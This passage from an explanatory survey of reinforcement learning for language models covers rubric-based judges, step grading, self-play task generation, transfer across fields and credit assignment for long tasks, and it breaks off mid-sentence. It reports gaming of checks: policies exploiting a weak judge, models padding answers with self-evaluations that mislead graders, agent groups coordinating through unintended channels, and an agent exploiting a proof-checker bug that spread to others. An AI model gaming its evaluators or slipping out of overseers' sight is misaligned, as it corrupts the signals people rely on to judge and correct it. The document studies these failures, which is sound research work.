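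GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, was the judge that supplied the rewards. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such a judge is in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

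At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues counted how many of the training judge's new credits for meeting criteria all three panel members rejected.

| Judge in training | Medical credits rejected | Science credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training was therefore not real. On HealthBench, the medical policy's score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving at the end of training.

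Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was only on the right topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

A stronger judge did not fix the problems with the rubrics themselves. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

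Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easy, but listing every way it could mislead or ramble is very hard. The trained model's answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This explanation fits the data, though the experiments do not prove it. The experiments also used only one training run per setting, and the panel consisted of models that may share blind spots.

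Rubrics can usefully supplement checkable rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites an experiment that used checkable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The mixture worked better than either kind of reward alone.

### Grading the steps

A reward for the final result treats every step of an answer alike. A step grader instead scores each step, given the problem and the reasoning so far. If a 20-step proof goes wrong at step 12, the policy can still learn that the first 11 steps were sound.

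Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that rewarding only the answer can produce reasoning that the model doesn't rely on or that is too unclear to check. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle. To test whether a model relied on its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at different points and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. To test whether the reasoning was clear enough to check, they removed the answer and asked another model to work it out from the reasoning, with and without the original question. If the two results differed, the reasoning was missing information needed to work out the answer.

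RL raised a 3-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy, but its answers relied less on its written reasoning on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning became less clear on 17. On many tasks, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. A grader that scored each reasoning step on those tasks would have been marking an explanation that had little to do with how the model got the answer. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for clarity and for reliance on the reasoning, the reasoning improved and accuracy stayed about the same.

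Those rewards score the reasoning as a whole, so the result supports supervising the reasoning but doesn't show that a model can reliably find the faulty step in a long proof. The clarity measure can also give a high score to reasoning that leaves out necessary steps. LongTraceRL, a method described in the rubric survey, comes closer to grading each step because it checks intermediate findings as well as the final answer. It can therefore score a well-reasoned correct answer higher than a lucky guess.

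Small errors add up when a grader marks many steps. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps will reject at least one step in 63% of valid 100-step proofs, assuming its errors are independent. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a policy can get a higher reward by padding its answer with trivial steps.

### A model as its own judge

A model can also grade its own answers, which removes the need for a separate judge. This can work where checking is easier than solving, as it is for a Sudoku. But a model has the same misconceptions when it grades as when it answers, so one that has learned a false claim will tend to write it, mark it correct and become more confident in it through training. Using the model's confidence as the reward, which Gunjal and colleagues say some researchers have tried, has the same weakness.

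Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier evidence that gains measured by a model's own grading may not carry over to stronger graders. They also mention a case in which models learned to add long self-evaluations that misled the judge.

In the same paper, Mahmoud and colleagues found a safer use for a model's own probabilities. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and calculated how likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. That likelihood should rise as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, this measure's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. It peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, while the weak judge's score was still rising at or near the end of training.

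The researchers used this measure to decide when to stop but did not include it in the reward. If they had, the policy could probably have raised it without improving, for example by ignoring the rubric and writing the same answers either way.

### Outcomes measured in the world

Silver and Sutton object to all of these methods because the methods reward an action according to what someone thinks of it before seeing its results. For example, an expert might rate a health assistant's advice without finding out what happens to the patient. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement and argue that it puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate.

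The argument is strong for something like move 37, where experts would have rejected the better action. It is weaker when people can recognise a good result that they couldn't have produced, as when readers prefer a novel that none of them could write. The limit is therefore what raters can appreciate, which may be well above what they can do. Tools or more time can raise it further, but at some point an answer is good for reasons no rater can follow, and their preferences then contain no useful information.

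Silver and Sutton's alternative is the grounded reward, a signal that comes from the consequences of an action. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor could learn from exam results, and a materials-design system could learn from the measured strength of its materials. People can also give grounded feedback, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it tasted good. An expert who approves of the recipe after only reading it is prejudging the cake.

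They suggest a neural network that combines signals to suit each user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust its choice of signals. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

The essay offers no experiment to support this proposal. The closest it comes to a result is mentioning data-centre cooling, where DeepMind reported in 2016 that AI had cut Google's cooling bill by 40%. Cooling is an unusually easy case because a meter measures nearly everything the owner cares about. Many other consequences take months or years to appear.

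The main objection is that measurable quantities are also proxies. A drug that slows the heart lowers a user's resting heart rate without making them fitter, and a tutor can raise exam results by drilling old papers. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that sales have the same problem. Most products in an ordinary home have flaws that buyers would have paid to avoid but did not notice, so companies had little reason to fix them. A system rewarded for sales would have no more reason to fix them than those companies did.

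*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, agrees that powerful future AI will learn mainly through RL but disputes that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such a system act as people want. Silver and Sutton suggest that users can correct a bad reward over time, much as people change a target when they see colleagues gaming it, but they concede that this offers no guarantee.

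Grounded rewards that users can correct still depend on human judgment. Users can correct only the harm they notice, so an assistant that improved the measured numbers while causing hidden damage would get good feedback. Judging results is still better than judging plans, because some mistakes become obvious once they happen. Grounded rewards therefore raise the ceiling Silver and Sutton describe, but they don't remove it unless the measurement captures what the user wants.

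### Hard-to-verify proofs at OpenAI

The best-known success in the middle of the table came in July 2025, when an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score of 35 out of 42 was enough for a gold medal, and 26 of the 630 human contestants scored higher. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without internet access or mathematical software.

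Unlike AlphaProof the year before, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so no program could check them. Three former medallists graded each proof, and all agreed that the five were correct. Noam Brown, one of the three researchers in the core team, said he could not grade the proofs himself, although he had studied mathematics at university.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, who led the work (not the Wei of verifier's law), said that progress on hard-to-verify tasks was the early sign that made the team optimistic. Most earlier RL had relied on rewards a program could check. The team avoided Lean because it wanted methods that would work outside mathematics, and informal reasoning applies to far more of the world's problems than a formal language does. Sheryl Hsu, the third member, told Scientific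 American that grading outputs "that aren't single answers" had contributed a lot to the result.

The model also declined to answer the sixth problem, although the team had used a lot of computing power on it. This matters almost as much as the correct proofs when work is hard to check. Brown recalled mathematicians complaining that earlier models gave convincing but wrong answers, which they had to read line by line to find the error.

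The team did not explain in these interviews how it graded proofs during training, so outsiders can't tell which of the substitutes it used. The three medallists cannot have graded the training proofs, since RL needs grades for a very large number of attempts. The result is good evidence that RL can work without a formal checker, but an informal proof is still much easier to judge than an essay. Alex Wei said that experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, whereas readers of a poem will disagree.

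Brown also expected testing to slow progress, because if a model thinks about a problem for 1,500 hours, a single test takes two months. This was not yet a problem at the time, when the longest runs lasted about an hour and a half.

### Scoring general ability beyond the human level

Genewein and colleagues describe a larger version of the same difficulty, which they call the "evaluation problem". AI systems can keep improving only if developers have feedback that is quick, detailed and still accurate above human level. Without such feedback, training may stall or reward the wrong behaviour.

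Reward hacking had become more elaborate by 2026. Genewein and colleagues point to recent incidents in which developers gave groups of AI agents a goal, an automated evaluator and a lot of computing power. When the usual approaches failed, the agents began to coordinate and try other approaches, sometimes through unintended communication channels. Evaluators are designed to detect expected behaviour, so they can miss nearly everything else. Genewein and colleagues consider such incidents unlikely to be isolated bugs, because testing general ability takes a large, complicated set of programs with many places for errors.

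They also describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, who had a group of agents prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The method spread quickly to other agents, but some objected, told the others that this was cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to impose penalties or reach the experimenters.

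The case is encouraging because AI monitors noticed something the automatic checker had missed, but it also shows that even a formal proof, near the top of the table, is only as reliable as the software around it. Developers have a commercial reason to fix cheating they can see, since it makes their products worse. Cheating is harder to deal with when the answer looks good to everyone who checks it.

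When a system surpasses human ability, comparing its answers with the best human ones becomes much less useful. So does human feedback, because people can't review enough of the work or understand it well enough. A single task may still have a reliable test, as Go does. But Genewein and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to design a finite set of tests that measures general superhuman ability rather than performance on separate tasks.

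They suggest two directions. One is to automate the writing of tests, for example by having one system set problems for another or having systems compete in zero-sum games. Competition needs no human judge, so Go programs' ratings could keep rising long after the programs had passed every professional. But it shows only which system is better at that contest, and KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack show that a high rating can miss serious weaknesses.

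The other approach is to give systems an open-ended goal, such as advancing science, where progress is measurable and requires general ability. Such a goal is closer to what people want from AI and harder to satisfy with a narrow trick. But discoveries are rare and take time to confirm, so the feedback would be slow and noisy.

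## Supplying enough varied tasks, and whether skill carries over

Even with a perfect reward, a program can't learn without tasks to practice on. AlphaZero needed only one task, because it played against itself and so faced a stronger opponent as it improved. To build a program that is good at most kinds of work, developers can train it on tasks from every field, or train it on a few fields and hope the skill carries over to the rest. Training on every field takes far more tasks than people can write by hand, so developers increasingly use software to generate them.

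### Open-endedness as a stream of new and learnable things

So far, "open-ended" has described tasks with no fixed list of problems and no agreed score. Hughes and colleagues use the word for a system that keeps producing things, which they call artifacts. An observer studies the artifacts up to time t and predicts a later one, from time T. Let ℓ(t,T) be the error of that prediction, and E its average. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

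- **Novelty.** For every t and every T > t, there is a later time T′ with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]. Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- **Learnability.** Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]. Studying more of the artifacts always improves the prediction.

A television that shows random static fails the first condition, because the observer soon knows everything there is to know about static. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it fails the second, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

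AlphaGo counts as open-ended, with the successive versions of its policy as the artifacts. Its moves surprise professionals, who can improve by studying them but still lose to later versions. A language model trained on a fixed data set does not count, because an observer able to model that data set eventually has nothing left to learn. Such a model may still look open-ended to a person, since nobody can remember everything in its training data. Hughes and colleagues accept that the argument against open-endedness is weaker if the model is retrained on new data or given new material in its prompt.

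The definition is hard to apply strictly because no finite test can show that something less predictable will always come later. A system can therefore also count as open-ended up to a time limit. For training, the definition is most useful for describing two ways a supply of tasks can fail. The tasks can stop being new, or they can be new but contain nothing to learn.

### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach most

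Suppose a policy solves a task with probability p and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If θ is the log-odds of success, as in the earlier GRPO example, then p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The average reward is p, and its slope is

dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

This is also the variance of the reward. It is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and close to zero when the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, the slope is about 0.01, so the same small change in θ improves the success rate only 1/25 as much as at 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, reduces the difference in update size to a factor of five, but only if the group of attempts contains a success.

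High variance doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. Guessing the result of a coin toss has a success rate of 50%, and so the highest possible variance, but practice will never improve that success rate because the toss, like the randomly switched television, is random.

### Billions of tasks in a game world

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates the tasks. The software lays out terrain on a grid and adds players and objects, such as purple spheres and black pyramids. It then builds each player's goal from simple relations: being near, being on, seeing or holding something. A goal might be either to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or to see an opponent. The agent earns a reward of 1 at every time step in which its goal is met. Hide and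 seek needs only two goals, one for a player who must see the other and one for a player who must stay out of sight.

After training on 700,000 games, the final agent earned some reward in 95% of the held-out tasks. The rest were impossible for people too, for example because the agent had to make an opponent pick something up. Earning some reward is a weak test, since it takes only a single good moment. But on hand-designed tasks, which included versions of hide and seek and capture the flag far outside its training, the agent averaged at least 65% of the best possible score.

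The system kept replacing the training tasks to suit the agent's current ability. When Stooke and colleagues sampled tasks evenly instead, performance fell by about 65%.

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, also had to discover the rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a world where bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube, and where such rules can be hidden from the player. AdA gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets between trials, but AdA remembers what happened, so it can experiment first and then use what it found, without any change to its network weights.

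This version of XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion and was tested on 1,000 new ones of the same kind. On over 80% of these, it scored higher with more trials. On another 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved from trial to trial about as quickly as people did, although lag may have lowered the human scores.

Two experiments tested how the supply of tasks affected the result:

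- **Size.** Agents that trained on 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size that trained on 200 million. The difference was largest on the tasks they found hardest, and a larger network benefited more.
- **Selection.** Sampling tasks evenly gave much worse results than either of two methods for finding tasks at the edge of AdA's ability. The better method kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most room for improvement.

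The task counts overstate this variety. Combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games gives 25 billion tasks, but they all involve moving coloured shapes around. People could solve a task that involved using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not, probably because such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA showed little that was new after about a month of training, which they blame on the limited richness of the tasks and size of the network.

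Changing tasks gradually can also let agents learn very hard ones. Hughes and colleagues give the example of POET, which trains a population of agents in simulated terrains that slowly mutate, and periodically moves agents from one terrain to another. Some agents eventually master terrains that agents never solve when trained on them directly.

### Models that set their own problems

Computer programs are a much richer source of tasks than coloured shapes, and a computer can still check the answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model write programming problems and solve them. The idea of one agent setting challenges for another is older, and *SPADE* (2026) traces it to work by Sukhbaatar and colleagues in 2017. In Absolute Zero, each round has four steps:

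1. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. If it works, its output becomes the correct answer.
3. The same model attempts the problem several times, and Python checks the results.
4. RL updates the model in both roles. A solution earns 1 if it is correct. A problem earns nothing if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise earns 1 minus the success rate.

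For example, a program might add up the digits of a number, so that 482 gives 14. The model can practise on it in three ways: predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that gives 14, or writing the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

With eight test attempts per problem, the expected reward for setting a problem is highest when the success rate is about 26%. Harder problems earn a larger reward if at least one attempt succeeds, but all attempts at a very hard problem usually fail, and then it earns nothing. At success rate p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

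| Solver's success rate | Variance of the solver's reward | Expected reward for setting the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The number of attempts therefore changes which problems the model learns to write. With 64 attempts, the peak moves to about 6%.

Absolute Zero's training contained no mathematics problems, but it raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for one 7-billion-parameter model and by 15.2 for a version specialised for code. Models that other developers had trained with RL on human-written programming problems improved by only 0.65 points on average. The comparison is imperfect because, as Du and colleagues showed, part of a base model's early improvement can come from learning the answer format. Absolute Zero's gains across all tests grew with model size, from 5.7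 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

The "zero" refers only to the data in this stage, since the model, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base trained on human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the human text too, starting two networks from random weights. One learned by RL to write programs for a very simple computer, and the other learned to predict the bytes those programs produced. The first earned rewards for output at the edge of what the second could predict. The second network became steadily better at predicting natural data as computing power increased, even though it had not trained on any. This result is striking support for the principle, but better prediction of bytes is still a long way from a useful skill.

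Other systems differ mainly in where the problems and answers come from. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero rewards its question-setter for mathematics problems that leave the solver uncertain and penalizes it for repetition. Agent0 adds tools and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. SPICE writes questions and answers from documents, so it can draw on facts from outside the model. *Learning What to Practice* itself proposes storing the causes of past errors and writing new questions about them. R-Few, from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), shows the question-setter a few human examples and keeps only problems of medium difficulty.

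### How these loops stall, drift and collapse

A model rewarded only for writing solvable problems could keep asking for 2 + 2, so these systems give no reward for problems that the solver always gets right. But a model can make problems harder without adding anything new, by joining unrelated ones together. If the solver gets each of two unrelated problems right 70% of the time, it will get both right 49% of the time. Under Absolute Zero's formula, joining them raises the reward for setting the problem from about 0.3 to 0.5.

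Bailey, Wen and colleagues observed this kind of drift in theorem proving in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026). Over long runs, the problem-setter began producing artificially complex problems that did not help the solver, and progress levelled off. They gave the same model a third role, as a guide that scored each new problem on how natural it was and how relevant to theorems the solver had not yet proved. In fewer than 80 rounds, the system passed the level at which their best ordinary RL method was expected to stop improving. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

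Some theory supports this remedy. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected, a program that proposes new theorems by moving at random from proved ones to their neighbours can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. They also propose choosing conjectures for their diversity, to avoid artificially complex ones. The proof depends on assumptions about how well a trained prover handles nearby theorems, which real models may not satisfy.

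Some loops fail much more abruptly. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and predict their output. In some runs, a filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. In others, anything readable was admitted. They also compared rewarding the model's predictions for matching the true output with rewarding them for agreeing with its other attempts. The model's accuracy started at about 14%.

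| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the true output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Agreeing with its other attempts | 67% | 0.2–0.7% |

Without the filter, the solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. The solver rewarded for true outputs failed because the training data filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displayed a number.

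Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters the training data matters more than the reward, but their second experiment limits that conclusion. They repeated the test in a tiny programming language whose programs always output a single whole number. There, the solver with the true-output reward stayed near its starting accuracy even without the filter, while the one with the agreement reward still got much worse. The filter is itself a check against reality because it runs the program, and no equivalent exists for an essay.

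The filtered runs eventually stalled too. The model learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 while it reused old problems. After that it hardly learned at all. By then, fewer than 1% of its new problems were valid and of suitable difficulty. Allowing a few invalid programs did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside.

Some loops stall sooner than others. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions with a search engine, reports early progress, then little or no gain from further rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies the idea to problems with images. An 8-billion-parameter model's score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still increasing after five.

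RL on self-set problems may also be a poor way to learn new facts. *SE-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can study the documentation of an unfamiliar programming interface and then use the interface without the documentation. Absolute Zero's method scored 0. When the model instead imitated solutions to problems it had written, with the documentation removed during training, it scored 22.5%. The problems were therefore good enough to learn from, but RL did not teach the model the interface.

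Most of the successes involve a program that can check answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, says the approach works "remarkably well" in those cases, and its examples include formal proofs and programs for geographic data. *G-Zero* (2026) tries to extend the approach to open-ended writing. A question-setter looks for the model's weak points and writes hints, and the model learns to answer as if it had seen them. The only signal is an internal measure of how difficult the question is and how informative the hint is. *G-Zero*'s claim that this proves models can improve without any outside judgement is too strong, because a hint based on a misconception can also greatly change a model's answer.

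### How many tasks recent models train on

Most of the published figures come from developers of open models, who count different things as an "environment". It may be one software project with a single bug to fix, or a generator that can produce any number of puzzles.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 90,000 tasks taken from real sources for programming agents, and also tasks in web development, terminal use and general tool use. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a model with over 100 billion parameters trained on mathematics, code, science, logic, research and software engineering. Its training environments were a small part of a public collection that had grown to more than 500 and covered areas such as law, finance and tax.

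Writing environments by hand is slow, so developers automate that as well. The method in the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) starts from a description of a field, generates tools and databases for it, and checks which tools depend on which others. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) used between 2.3 and 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments, or under 30,000 per environment, and about half of the candidates did not make it into the final set. Generating tasks therefore takes little compute, but making them different enough from one another to be worth adding is harder.

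*Agent-World* (2026) trained models on between 0 and 1,978 environments to measure the effect of adding more. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the improvement coming from the first 500 environments. About half of the average gain came from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. Some of the environments may have taught a specific missing skill rather than making the model better at using tools in general.

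Developers who have a large collection of tasks still have to decide which ones the model should practise next. *Maco-RL* (2026) trains a 27-billion-parameter model on software, terminal and office-assistant tasks. For most of these kinds of task, it sorts the tasks by difficulty into three groups and draws 60% of the practice from a "reinforcement" group, 20% from a "frontier" group and 20% from a "history" group.

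### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

If skill carries over from one field to another, developers need fewer tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. One copy imitated a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems, and another trained with RL on the same problems using only the final answers. The RL model did better at mathematics, and beat the imitator by 17.1 points on a programming test and 1.8 on a set of difficult science questions. It also improved slightly on tasks that involve little reasoning, whereas models trained by imitation often got worse at them.

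*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later found less consistent results with the same base model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Both were trained with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems, and separate copies were trained to imitate 40,000 solutions by a larger Qwen model. RL improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tests it improved one and made the other worse. The Gemma imitator got worse at everything outside mathematics. The Qwen imitator also got worse at many things, but it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and beat the RL models on the difficult science questions. Its teacher was also a Qwen model, which probably made the solutions easier to learn from.

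Cheng and colleagues explain these results by separating choosing a strategy from carrying it out. Suppose a base model chooses among strategies A, B and C, and either A or B solves the training problems. In their simplified theory, RL removes C and keeps A and B in their original proportions. If the teacher demonstrated only A, imitation keeps only A.

| Strategy | Base model | After RL | After imitation |
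|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 0% |

A new task that needs B becomes easier after RL and impossible after imitation. A task that needs C becomes impossible after either. RL is therefore less likely than imitation to damage other skills, but it can still damage them.

Real models behave roughly like this. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16, so RL also made some rare strategies common. On BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

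### Which skills carry over

Within a field, skill carries over fairly well. *REASONING GYM* (2025) generates puzzles automatically, and RL on some kinds of algebra puzzle raised accuracy on other kinds by 11.7%. The gain was 6.3% in arithmetic, which the model already did well.

Whether training in one field improves skill in another depends heavily on the field being tested. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, and tested each copy on all four. Every kind of training improved mathematics. Science improved somewhat with training on the other fields, but logic and puzzles each improved almost only with training on that same field. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar split across six fields. Mathematics, code and science gained from training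 on other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables needed training data from their own field.

That paper's explanation is that models read a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any RL can bring out what they already know. It mentions earlier work in which even meaningless rewards improved mathematics scores. If this explanation is right, much of what looks like transfer to mathematics is the model getting better at using existing knowledge, and the training field contributes little. It would also account for part of Absolute Zero's gain. Harder problems in mathematics and code benefited less from training in other fields, which fits the explanation.

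Skill can also transfer in only one direction. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared existing models before and after RL. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on code, but lost 0.27% on tasks that depend on specialist knowledge. Models trained on specialist-knowledge tasks gained 21.40% on mathematics and 12.16% on code, more than they gained on the specialist tasks themselves. The models differed in more than their training tasks, but the paper's controlled experiment also found no transfer from mathematics or code to specialist-knowledge tasks.

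In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), RL on mathematics improved performance on unseen mathematics problems at every level of difficulty but barely helped with code or science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that RL on mathematics preserves other skills better than imitation does, but brings only limited gains outside mathematics. By contrast, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* says that large-scale RL on programming agents also improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Programming agents have to plan, use tools and recover from errors, which many other jobs also require, so training them may build more transferable skill than training on competition problems. However, the report comes from the model's developer and does not compare this training with an equal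 amount of training on other tasks.

The direct way to address weak transfer is to train on every field at once. In the six-field experiment, training on an even mixture improved general reasoning, with little sign of interference between fields. This approach works for any field in which developers can generate tasks and check the results. For work such as company strategy, where they can't easily do either, a model would have to rely on skill carried over from other fields. The experiments with knowledge-heavy tasks suggest that training on mathematics and code alone won't provide that skill.

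## Long projects and learning that continues after training

Work such as company strategy is also hard to practise because its results arrive late. An agent that spends three weeks building a product may take tens of thousands of actions before anyone knows whether customers want it. Working out which of those actions contributed to the result is called the credit assignment problem.

GRPO does little to distinguish the actions that helped an attempt from those that hurt it, since every token gets the same advantage. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of this problem, Chenchen Zhang (2026) writes that this works reasonably well for short answers, such as the 500 or so tokens of a school mathematics solution. But in one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged 64 turns (each an action and the response to it) and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If such an attempt fails because of a wrong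 command at turn 3, dozens of correct actions afterwards get the same penalty as the mistake.

### How few results a month buys

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of an agent for four weeks, and each copy takes one action every 30 seconds. The last column shows how often the policy can improve if every copy has to finish its task before each update.

| Length of task | Actions per result | Results in four weeks | Rounds of training |
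|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4 | 20 million | 20,160 |
| 12 minutes | 24 | 3.4 million | 3,360 |
| 1 hour | 120 | 672,000 | 672 |
| 1 day | 2,880 | 28,000 | 28 |
| 1 week | 20,160 | 4,000 | 4 |
| 4 weeks | 80,640 | 1,000 | 1 |

Xiaomi used about 25,000 attempts for one training step of MiMo-V2.6. If each task took a day, the whole month would allow roughly one such step. Buying more computers produces more results but not more rounds of learning, because the agent still has to finish one four-week project before it can apply what it learned to the next.

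Each result also provides little evidence about any one decision. If a choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, detecting the difference with reasonable confidence takes about 20,000 attempts with each option, which is more than the month's supply of day-long attempts. Each attempt tests many decisions at once, but every other decision adds noise to the comparison.

Successes also become rarer in longer tasks, as in the 50-choice task. In a simulated task from *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), the policy needed over 12 million samples to succeed once. The paper proves that when only the final result earns a reward, the ratio of useful signal to noise shrinks exponentially as the number of necessary intermediate steps grows.

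### Estimating value along the way

The classic remedy is a value function, which estimates the chance of eventual success from the current state, as AlphaGo's value network did. An action's credit is then the change in that estimate:

credit = V(state after the action) − V(state before it)

Suppose a project starts with a 40% chance of success. Choosing a good supplier raises it to 60%, a design mistake lowers it to 25%, a redesign raises it to 70%, and the product then succeeds. Each step's credit is the change in the chance of success, so the credits are +20, −35, +45 and +30 points. The mistake gets a penalty even though the project succeeded. The credits add up to 60, the difference between the final 100% and the initial 40%.

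The estimates can also be trained before projects finish. In temporal difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, training moves each estimate towards the one that follows it. If the redesign reliably leads to states with good prospects, the policy can learn to favour it before any product reaches the market. But errors spread the same way, because the method trains estimates on other estimates.

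For language models, the hard part is getting good estimates. *TRACE* (2026) trains search agents on questions with known answers. After each search, a fixed model measures how much more predictable the correct answer has become. If the answer's probability rises from 2% to 3% after the first search and to 40% after the second, the second gets most of the credit. The paper acknowledges that this method may not work when the right output is a long program or depends on a user's vague wishes, as in much open-ended work.

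Other methods do not use a separate value network. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with comparisons of individual steps, and sets the balance for each decision according to how improbable the model's output was. Its method had the highest average success rates of those compared, but the tests covered only two small benchmarks and models of at most 7 billion parameters.

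### Checking intermediate work

*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent evidence for rewarding partial progress. Earlier collections of training tasks for software agents were large, but the tasks were short, and a fast commercial model typically needed two minutes or less per attempt. The same model took a median of 12.4 minutes on the paper's 1,170 tasks.

Each task starts from a correct solution. To make a database task, for example, software generates a shop's complete sales records, then damages the files by duplicating some records, deleting others and changing formats. The agent has to repair them. Because the software created the damage, it knows what the files should look like after every stage, and it can score the agent's progress Φ from 0 to 1. A stage can't score higher than the stages it depends on. The reward is

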